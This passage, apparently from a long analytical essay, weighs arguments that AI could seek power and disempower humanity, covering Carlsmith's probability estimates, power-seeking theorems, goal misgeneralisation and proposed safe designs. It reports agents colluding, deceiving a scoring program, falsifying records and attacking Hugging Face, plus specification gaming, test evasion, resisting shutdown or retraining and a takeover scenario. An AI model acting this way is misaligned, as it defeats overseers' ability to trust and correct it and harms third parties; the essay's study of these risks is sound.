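| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
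| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The dead-end claim bears directly only on the 65%. The other five estimates multiply to 7.9%, which is the chance of catastrophe once the technology is available. Somebody who is persuaded that LLMs lead nowhere might cut the first estimate to 30%, and the total would fall to 2.4%. (Carlsmith thought that anything below 10% would be "weirdly confident".)

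But he picked 2070 so that readers or their children could expect to see who was right, and he says later dates would raise the figure. Suppose the same sceptic gives a 90% chance that another design will succeed by 2120. If the other estimates stay the same, the total risk by then is 7.1%, so most of the risk has been postponed. To remove it, the sceptic would have to show that *no* design will ever work. LeCun would find that hard to argue, since he is building an alternative design himself.

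The dead-end claim might not lower the first estimate much, either. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require human-level AI, and he says explicitly that the system needn't be able to learn during use. An LLM that forgot every conversation and couldn't load a dishwasher might still qualify if it planned well enough and was better than any person at hacking and scientific research. LLMs could therefore be a dead end for human-level AI and still lead to the systems he worries about.

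Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, shows how the two questions get mixed up. Newport argues that scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough to reach superintelligence, which, if it's possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away". He expects more cyberattacks, but not extinction. He also insists, correctly, that AI is not the same thing as LLMs. But then a limit on LLMs leaves other routes to superintelligence open, and his argument is only about how soon it might arrive. He dismisses the idea of AI that improves itself as a trope from the 1960s. The idea does date from then, but METR's finding that Anthropic's use of its own AI explains most of the company's recent acceleration, if it holds up, suggests that a limited version of the process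 Good described has begun.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the report's individual steps. Certainty that the technology will arrive would, on its own, raise the estimate only to 7.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other steps, or about catastrophes that don't fit his six steps.

Small changes in the estimates change the result a lot. Multiplying 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95% gives about 20%, while multiplying 50%, 70%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 95% gives less than 1%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses ranged from about 1% to 40%. His calculation is therefore a poor way to measure the risk, though it is useful for finding where two people disagree.

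Some critics distrust the argument because it relies on a long chain of uncertain assumptions. Each may fail or take decades, which can make the danger look remote. Alexander replies that it's hard to choose honest numbers that put the chance of the full disaster within a decade below 5–10%. But he doesn't show the calculation, and Carlsmith's original figures gave only 5% over nearly five decades.

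Carlsmith takes the problem more seriously. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high one. He therefore tried a three-step version, which also comes to about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). But he admits that the scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

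### Whether engineers can set the goals

An argument that applies to every design can still be wrong, and it is harder to test because evidence from one kind of system may not carry over to another. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on extinction risk, and several said experiments were only a small part of their reason for concern. In October 2023, she judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive" and found no public example of an AI seeking power against its makers' wishes. After the attack on Hugging Face, it is harder to claim that no such example exists.

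Her review supports the part of the premise about specification gaming more strongly than the part about goal misgeneralisation. Specification gaming is common, both in AI and in human institutions that reward people for meeting targets. Examples of misgeneralisation were few, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. None of the failures she found, of either kind, was catastrophic.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting ice cream, fame and contraception. They argue that training an AI to be helpful could similarly leave it with goals that have little to do with helping anyone.

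Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the humans it had produced so far and change the process. Nobody had to sell the results to customers or comply with European law either. He also thinks that AI might help to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI clever enough to find a solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a right solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds this too strong, because he thinks some systems could well be good enough to contribute useful ideas and still safe enough to use.

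However, if engineers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to tell only lies they won't catch, and it would pass their tests either way. The better a system understands what its testers want to see, the less they can learn about its goals from a good result.

The evidence so far supports a modest version of the premise, that goals are hard to set with current methods, but it doesn't show that setting them is impossible. Uncertainty about this accounts for much of the difference between Carlsmith's 40% for this step and the 95–99% that Alexander attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares's institute for the whole argument. Alexander's own estimate is below 25%.

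### Whether it would act on them and seek power

The premise about agents was more doubtful when Carlsmith wrote than it is now. He left a 20% chance that collections of specialised tools would do the valuable work, and noted that people have often wrongly assumed that a machine needs human abilities to do a human task. Companies have since found agents useful. Newport himself says millions of software developers use them every day.

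LeCun objects to the premise about power for reasons unrelated to LLMs. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines won't have it because they didn't evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument.

Instrumental convergence doesn't require AI to have an urge to dominate, so this is a good answer only to somebody who expected one. Carlsmith points out that most people have little reason to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the effort would bring them too little, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People mostly refrain from seeking power because it's hard to get, others would stop them, or they think taking it would be wrong. A very capable AI would find power easier to get, and might not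 share the moral objection.

A better version of the objection is that engineers could train systems not to consider such plans. An AI that runs an electricity grid could wrongly favour one town over another during storms for years without ever thinking of hacking into more computers to do it better. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, and he calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim that training might make false. But he worries that the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that more power would help, and then ignore that fact every time, which seems to him "a delicate dance". It's fairly certain that most goals give a system a *reason* to gain power, but much less certain that a system trained not to seek power would act on that reason.

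### Whether people could keep control

Intelligence doesn't guarantee power. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that every obstacle Sable faces is also a place where people could stop it. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could check their orders, and cheap AI systems could read everything a more powerful one writes. Sable would also face billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents, not all of them on its side.

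A clever machine also can't discover everything by thinking. Nielsen describes the view that much of science depends on slow observation, so even a large number of superhumanly brilliant scientists might help surprisingly little. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks but also to run into new ones.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories and institutions had to change first. In their view, the risk depends on how much power people give AI systems, and people can limit that power with restricted access, monitoring and fail-safes, even if the systems' goals are imperfect. Their argument doesn't depend on LLMs being weak, so it's a better reason for calm than the claim that LLMs are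 a dead end.

Carlsmith replies that people may hand over the power themselves. He imagines chimpanzees that scientists have made cleverer than humans, and that would seize power if they got the chance. If they could design a vaccine during a pandemic, win an election or make somebody a billion dollars, a lot of people would want to use them despite the risk, and anyone who refused would fall behind. In the same way, many AI systems, none of them fully under control, could end up running most of the economy and most scientific research. That would be enough for humans to lose power, even if no single AI escaped and conquered the world.

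The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would make a sudden takeover much less likely and give people time to notice problems. But it would leave open what happens after several decades of competition to automate more.

The most hopeful objection is that mistakes will come gradually and people will correct them. Carlsmith agrees that early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans, as accidents did for nuclear power in some countries. But he gives several reasons not to rely on this. A fix may hide a problem without solving it. More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so the warnings may stop even as the danger grows. People may also understand a warning without acting on it, as with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in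 the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that lessons from AI too weak to kill everyone won't carry over to AI that could. Kraus replies that they never show why those lessons would suddenly stop applying. If capabilities rise in small steps, each generation of AI can help people test the next, and what they learn may remain useful.

Sable's story can be roughly compared with real events. Sable's makers do no serious safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in December 2025, and the leading companies do test their models. But according to OpenAI's incident report, the company didn't find out until 20 July 2026 that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. So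 correction did happen, but only after the damage was done, and the agents involved were far weaker than those the argument is about.

Critics often ask for a detailed account of how an AI would defeat humanity. Nielsen gives three reasons why no answer will satisfy them. Any route to extinction that people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. If a description were convincing enough, people would act to block that route. And those who could write a good one may prefer not to publish it. These difficulties are real, but they leave the premise about control without the kind of evidence governments usually expect before they pay for expensive precautions.

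### Disempowerment and extinction

The final premise combines two outcomes that aren't equally likely: AI taking control and human extinction. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world, yet they still exist. An AI that had taken control would need some further reason to kill everyone, though it wouldn't have to hate people. People might threaten its plans or compete with it for resources, or it might not care what its projects did to their food, water and air.

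Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction counts, and so does a future in which people survive but never regain control. His 5% estimate therefore covers more than the risk of extinction.

One objection is that losing control might turn out well, because any sufficiently intelligent being might come to understand what is good and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this. He argues that if engineers build a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it try to win, let alone try to reduce poverty. He thinks sharing power with AI might one day be the right choice, particularly if some systems deserve moral concern, but that people should make that choice deliberately. In his scenario, they don't get to choose. He put the chance that such a loss of control would be a catastrophe at 95% and gave no separate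 estimate for human extinction.

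## Evidence from systems that are not transformers

Programs other than language models also pursue the wrong goals, so a different design might not remove the danger. Researchers have observed this since at least the 1990s, both in evolving software and in small networks trained on video games. There is less evidence that such systems would seek power. Most of it consists of theorems, and several philosophers doubt that the theorems support a prediction of catastrophe.

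### Planning without language

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero planned at a superhuman level without any language. Its makers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. A convolutional network, which scans the board for local patterns, estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program used these estimates to explore lines of play. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

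AlphaZero supports the premise that AI can plan better than people, but only within a game. Like AlphaGo, it lacked strategic awareness. We also learn little from it about how hard goals are to set, because the rules of chess define winning completely, while most of what people want from a machine has no such definition.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on a boat-racing game. People who play the game try to finish the race, but the points come from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

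Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of such cases. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) rejects the usual arguments that AI will seek power on a catastrophic scale, but he accepts that these failures happen and describes two. In one, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the red brick's height. It earned the reward by turning the red brick over instead of stacking it. In the other, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering.

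Evolutionary search produces the same kind of failure without any training in the usual sense. A program makes many slightly altered copies of a design, keeps those that score best and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who use this method. Karl Sims, for example, selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over.

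In a more worrying story from the same collection, Charles Ofria bred small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because some mutants didn't copy themselves when given the test's inputs, and so escaped deletion. Selection alone was enough to produce programs that behaved differently during testing, even though they understood nothing about Ofria or his purpose.

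None of these systems used a transformer, and Ofria's programs weren't neural networks. The stories can't show how often such failures happen, because people collect the striking ones. The 2018 collection, for example, began with a call for anecdotes on mailing lists. Most of the failures were also easy to see and fix. Anyone watching the boat could tell that something had gone wrong, and its designers could have rewarded it for finishing the race.

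### The coin at the end of the level

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward matched exactly what the researchers wanted.

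The researchers trained a convolutional network on the game's pixels. A program generated many different levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a route, but the program always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level were therefore the same thing during training. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still avoided the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

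The CoinRun agent kept all its skill but used it for something nobody had asked for. This can do more harm than ordinary incompetence, such as falling into the first pit of an unfamiliar level. The agent still took some account of the coin, missing it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Other experiments in the paper had similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so the reward didn't determine which feature the agent would learn to seek. Another agent earned points for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were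 useless.

More varied training helped a lot in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in a new level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that learned the right goal by practising on the new levels without reward information. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on position until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

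These are real solutions, and they give some support to people who think engineers can correct such mistakes as they find them. But adding the right variety is easy for somebody who already suspects that the agent is confusing the coin with the wall. A system that runs a company's purchasing may have been trained on thousands of things that always went together, and nobody will think to separate them all.

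### Why most goals favour keeping options open

No one has shown a network like the CoinRun agent trying to take control of anything, so researchers have mostly studied power-seeking with mathematics. The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when an agent takes a given action in a given state. What happened earlier makes no difference. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent tries to maximise

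R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the states it passes through and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about later rewards.

Suppose a robot has two buttons in front of it. The left one switches it off for good. The right one opens a door to a hall, from which it can go to the kitchen, the garage or the garden and stay there. The robot therefore has four possible final states, and if it acts to maximize its average reward in the long run, it will head for whichever state gives the highest reward.

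Any four different numbers, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 10 in 6 of them, so the left button is best in 6 cases and the right button in 18. The robot has no urge to survive, and nobody has told it to avoid being switched off. The right button is best under three quarters of the possible reward functions simply because more final states lie behind the door. If a thousand lay behind it, the share would be 99.9%. But a robot that cared only about the next state (γ = 0) would choose each button equally often.

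*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general versions of this result. It defines the power of a state as the best reward an agent can obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the robot's rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Roughly, the main theorem is that if the long-run outcomes that can follow one action include a copy of those that can follow another, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as the second.

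This result applies to Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player would die by going left but could reach thousands of other final states by going elsewhere, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

These results assume an agent that always finds the best policy, and real agents don't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that assumption with a weaker one, that the decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n settings that lead to survival, and no two of the deadly settings share any of these, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. One example is a rule that reads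 a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. It doesn't maximise anything, but it survives under five of the six settings. A rule that walks into the ghost whatever the number is isn't retargetable.

Retargetability isn't specific to transformers either. A company wants a training method that can produce an agent for almost any task, and LeCun's planner would also have to accept many objectives to be useful. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more useful methods will be more retargetable, and therefore more prone to produce power-seeking.

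### What the theorems leave out

Turner and Tadepalli also give the example of an agent that picks its final state at random. In a game with one way to die and two ways to survive, it survives two times in three. By their definition it tends to seek power, though random choice of this kind is no reason for worry. The theorems are about how many settings lead to the larger set of outcomes, and they don't show that an agent would plan, deceive or fight to reach those outcomes.

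The count is also not a probability, because designers don't choose reward functions at random. A company that wants its robot to switch off at night will give "off" a high reward, and it needs only one reward function that works. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also write that learned policies are rarely optimal, that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

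A deeper problem, which Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote, is that a trained network may not pursue its reward at all. Reward changes the network during training, but that doesn't guarantee that the network will try to get reward afterwards. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching the coin but ran to the wall. A theorem about what most reward functions favour therefore doesn't directly apply to such an agent. Turner has since said it was a mistake to think in terms of optimal policies at all, although he still finds the theorems interesting for other reasons.

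In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a different objection to the argument. He first distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to get them. Bostrom conflates the two, but useful things aren't always worth the effort of getting them, as Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar company showed.

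He then grants Bostrom a great deal. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what it would probably do. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. In longer or more complicated choices, it leans towards actions with more predictable results, often towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. The last tendency agrees with Turner's result. For example, if the superintelligence can take one of 30 prizes, offered one a day, one of its possible plans takes the first prize and the other 29 begin by waiting, which keeps the later choices open.

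But an agent can endanger itself by keeping more choices open. Gallow's best example is a game in which the agent can either stop, and certainly live, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. If the game can last ten rounds, there are 11 plans, and 10 of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would therefore probably risk its life. Whether a preference for open options looks like self-preservation or recklessness depends on the situation, and Gallow argues that no one can tell by reasoning alone which situation a real superintelligence would face.

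Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He concludes that his three tendencies give some reason to worry but don't make catastrophe the default outcome. Southan, Ward and Semler question even the tendency he finds most plausible, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

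Gallow's argument is strongest against claims that extinction follows from logic alone. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who treats power-seeking as an empirical question, and it covers only random desires, which nobody expects a trained system to have. Training might make power-seeking less likely than it would be with random desires, because engineers discourage it, or more likely, because companies want agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles.

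Thorstad's objection is about how strongly an AI would want power. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that it would be willing to permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

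Thorstad adds that the known examples of wrongly learned goals never come close to that degree, and that many involve very simple systems. A language model is trained on text about nearly everything, so he thinks it is much less likely to confuse keys with chests. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

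### The attack on Hugging Face

A good answer in conversation may not predict what an agent does during a task. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some problems were impossible by mistake, because the weakness couldn't be used that way.

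OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but the agents found that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the problems, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive the scoring program, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. About 7% of the agent records that METR examined contained falsified entries, all of them small.

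About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, they were mainly looking for clues to how the scoring worked. In their reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help the other agents.

This weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, since these agents could identify the ethical problem but went ahead anyway. It doesn't weaken his argument about degree, because the agents were working toward passing scores, and nothing METR reports suggests that they were trying to gain lasting control over people.

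In both the attack and the boat race, AI systems pursued a score at the expense of what the score was meant to measure. The boat only circled a lagoon, while OpenAI's agents, without being asked, obtained stolen access, outside computing power and administrator rights because these helped with the score. This is a small-scale case of instrumental convergence in a real company's computers. The theory explains less well why some agents gave up any chance of passing their own test to run experiments for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would do this only if it already expected to fail, as some of these did.

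METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question matters most for the extinction-risk argument.

Wrong goals have appeared in evolved programs, convolutional networks and language-model agents, so replacing the transformer wouldn't by itself solve the problem of giving a system the right goals. The evidence for large-scale power-seeking is much weaker. The theorems give a reason to expect some pressure towards it in many designs, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents will sometimes take access they weren't given. Neither shows that a more capable system would be likely to try to take control from humanity, and I don't think anyone can reliably estimate that probability yet.

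## Whether another design could be safe by construction

Some researchers want to build AI so that its goals are under control from the start. LeCun wants to build safety rules into how the machine plans, Bengio wants a machine with no goals at all, and Russell wants one that is never certain what people want. If any of these designs works, at least one premise of the extinction-risk argument is false for machines built that way.

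### Guardrails inside the planning step

LeCun's planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun's 2024 slides divide this cost into two parts. The task cost T measures how far the final state is from the goal, and the guardrail cost G is high for any dangerous state along the way:

total cost = T(s_n) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_n)

Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the table. The straight route gets it there (T = 0) but passes within reach of a child, which adds a guardrail cost of 50. A longer route avoids the child but leaves the pan a metre short when the plan ends, for a total cost of 2, so the robot takes the longer route. If G applied only to the final state, the robot would go straight, because it would have passed the child by then.

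LeCun contrasts this with fine-tuning, which is how engineers try to make LLMs behave. He wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", a phrase from a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* In his design, the planner can only choose actions by minimising the costs, and the guardrails are immutable, so he expects that the system cannot bypass them.

This is a real advantage over a network whose goals nobody can read, but much depends on how the robot plans under uncertainty. If the child is in another room and there is a 1% chance that she runs into the robot's path, the straight route has an average cost of 0.5 and a worst-case cost of 50. LeCun's slides allow for planning with either number. A robot that plans for the average takes the risk, while one that plans for the worst case might hardly move, since almost any useful action could end badly.

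The faster module, which also appears in slides by LeCun (2022), learns from the planner and acts without this search. When it acts, the guardrails protect people only to the extent that it has learned to imitate safe plans.

### Who writes the costs, and what the system learns from them

In his 2022 paper, LeCun calls the fixed part of the cost module the intrinsic cost and suggests that it could include pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying people's praise and disliking their pain. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that the paper doesn't specify what code would produce these drives, and argues that nobody knows how to write it.

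Some of the suggested drives could make the machine harder to control. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Engineers could leave that drive out, but Byrnes thinks the system may need another, curiosity, to learn at all. Even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives a machine some reason to seek power.

To see how the social drives might work, he imagines people rating frames of video for whether, for example, someone nearby is happy, praising the robot, or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze the network and put it in the cost module. The robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

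Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun has in mind. But his more general objection applies to any imperfect guardrail, because a planner searches for plans that score well, including those that score well only by mistake. Suppose it compares 10,000 plans, and 2,000 of them are dangerous shortcuts that would outscore every safe plan if there were no guardrail. If the guardrail catches 99.9% of the shortcuts, two get through, and the planner chooses one of them.

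The cost module also has a learned part, the critic, which estimates future intrinsic costs so that the planner doesn't have to look far ahead. It can learn only from situations the robot has been in. If people have praised the robot only when they saw it finish a job, for instance, the critic may come to value having an audience more than finishing the job. The CoinRun agent made a similar mistake when it learned to run to the wall. LeCun's design could therefore fail in both ways that Hadshar describes, through specification gaming in the part people write and goal misgeneralisation in the part the system learns.

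Byrnes, who works on the problem full-time, thinks a solution probably exists, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others. He objects to the priorities in LeCun's paper, which he compares to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that spends only a few sentences on whether the species will care about people. He says other work on such a plan should stop until somebody has an answer.

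Simple physical guardrails, such as a limit on force near a person, look practical for household robots. It is much harder to write guardrails against deceiving people or gaining too much influence, and those behaviours matter most to the extinction-risk argument.

### The 2019 argument about coffee

LeCun and Russell had argued about safeguards in 2019, in a Facebook discussion of the article LeCun wrote with Zador. The transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, includes a more exact version of Russell's coffee example. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the best plan includes pressing it.

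LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. He said they could also add safeguards when problems appeared, and build specialised machines to stop any machine that went wrong.

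He is right about this example. If the coffee is worth 1 point, the robot gains 0.01 by pressing the button, so any larger penalty for disabling people would stop it. But the designer has to think of that penalty. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that he wanted to prevent that too.

Russell's real-world example was Facebook, which had built a system that reached billions of people and set it to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. The case supports both of them, since it shows that capable engineers choose bad objectives and can correct them afterwards.

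Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell might not be. Bengio also worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. LeCun agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that objectives must therefore be easy to update. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

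That position is hard to reconcile with his 2022 paper, where he says the intrinsic cost must be closed to both learning and outside modification. In 2019 he had suggested a way to combine the two, by having a system's handlers train another part of its objective. But then the handlers would be making corrections through the part that can learn the wrong lesson. A capable planner might also foresee that retraining would make it act in ways its present costs rate badly, which would give it a reason to avoid retraining.

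### A predictor without goals

Bengio has since become much more worried, and he founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop an alternative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions about it but doesn't pursue goals in it.

It would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by working out what each theory implies. In the standard Bayesian form, the answer weights each theory by how probable it is given the data:

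P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose an AI agent tries to change the settings on a company's server, and the company uses a Scientist AI to check the agent's actions. Under one theory, which has a probability of 80%, the change is routine and has a 1% chance of causing harm. Under another, which has a probability of 20%, the change would let outsiders in and has a 30% chance of causing harm. The overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. If the company accepts risks of up to 2%, it blocks the change, though it would have approved it based on the more likely theory alone.

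A Scientist AI would also be trained differently from an ordinary LLM. An LLM that reads many posts claiming a drug is safe learns to write that the drug is safe. A Scientist AI would treat each post as something a person wrote, possibly because the drug is safe, or because the person was mistaken or selling it.

Bengio and colleagues want to keep AI systems from developing goals by accident. A forecast can influence what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election might keep her supporters at home. A system rewarded for accuracy in the real world could learn to make such self-fulfilling forecasts, so the researchers propose a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the world. People could also ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling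 forecasts, but the answer may be less useful to someone acting in a world where everyone has seen the forecast.

They also claim that such a system would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation brings it closer to that solution. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and a real system would be an approximation. Nobody has shown how close the approximation would have to be before people could trust it to judge the plans of a more capable agent. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report tests of a working Scientist AI.

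If the plan works, the premises about agents and goals do not hold for the predictor itself. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user can turn it into an agent. The user asks which action would best achieve some goal, carries it out, tells the system what happened and asks again. A short program can repeat these steps thousands of times a day. Bengio and colleagues rely on technical guardrails, secure access and the law to prevent this, so the design protects against accidental loss of control better than against misuse.

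Competition is another obstacle. Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments are under pressure to build more autonomous systems, because autonomy brings profit and military advantage. A company whose agents can finish a week's work unsupervised has little reason to replace them with a system that only answers questions. The authors see global coordination as the only solution, and hope it will be easier if people can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

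The guardrail seems more likely to survive this competition than the full alternative, because companies could add it to the agents they already sell. It would still slow the agents down, and companies would be tempted to raise the acceptable risk from 2% to 5% whenever it blocked something profitable.

### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell's proposal keeps the agent but changes its goal. The machine should try to give people what they want, remain uncertain about what that is, and treat their behaviour as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out what this implies for shutdown.

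In their game, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot and the person always get the same payoff, which is 0 if the robot is switched off.

Suppose a robot is thinking of clearing out its owner's attic. It estimates a 70% chance that she would be pleased, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance that it would throw away something precious, which is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth

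0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it waits, and she always knows what she wants, she allows a good clear-out and stops a bad one:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot prefers to wait even without a rule about obeying. If she switches it off, it learns that the clear-out was a mistake.

This works only because her decision tells the robot something. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5, which is less than acting. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction q of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13q, so the robot still waits as long as she is wrong in fewer than 46% of cases. A more confident robot is much less patient:

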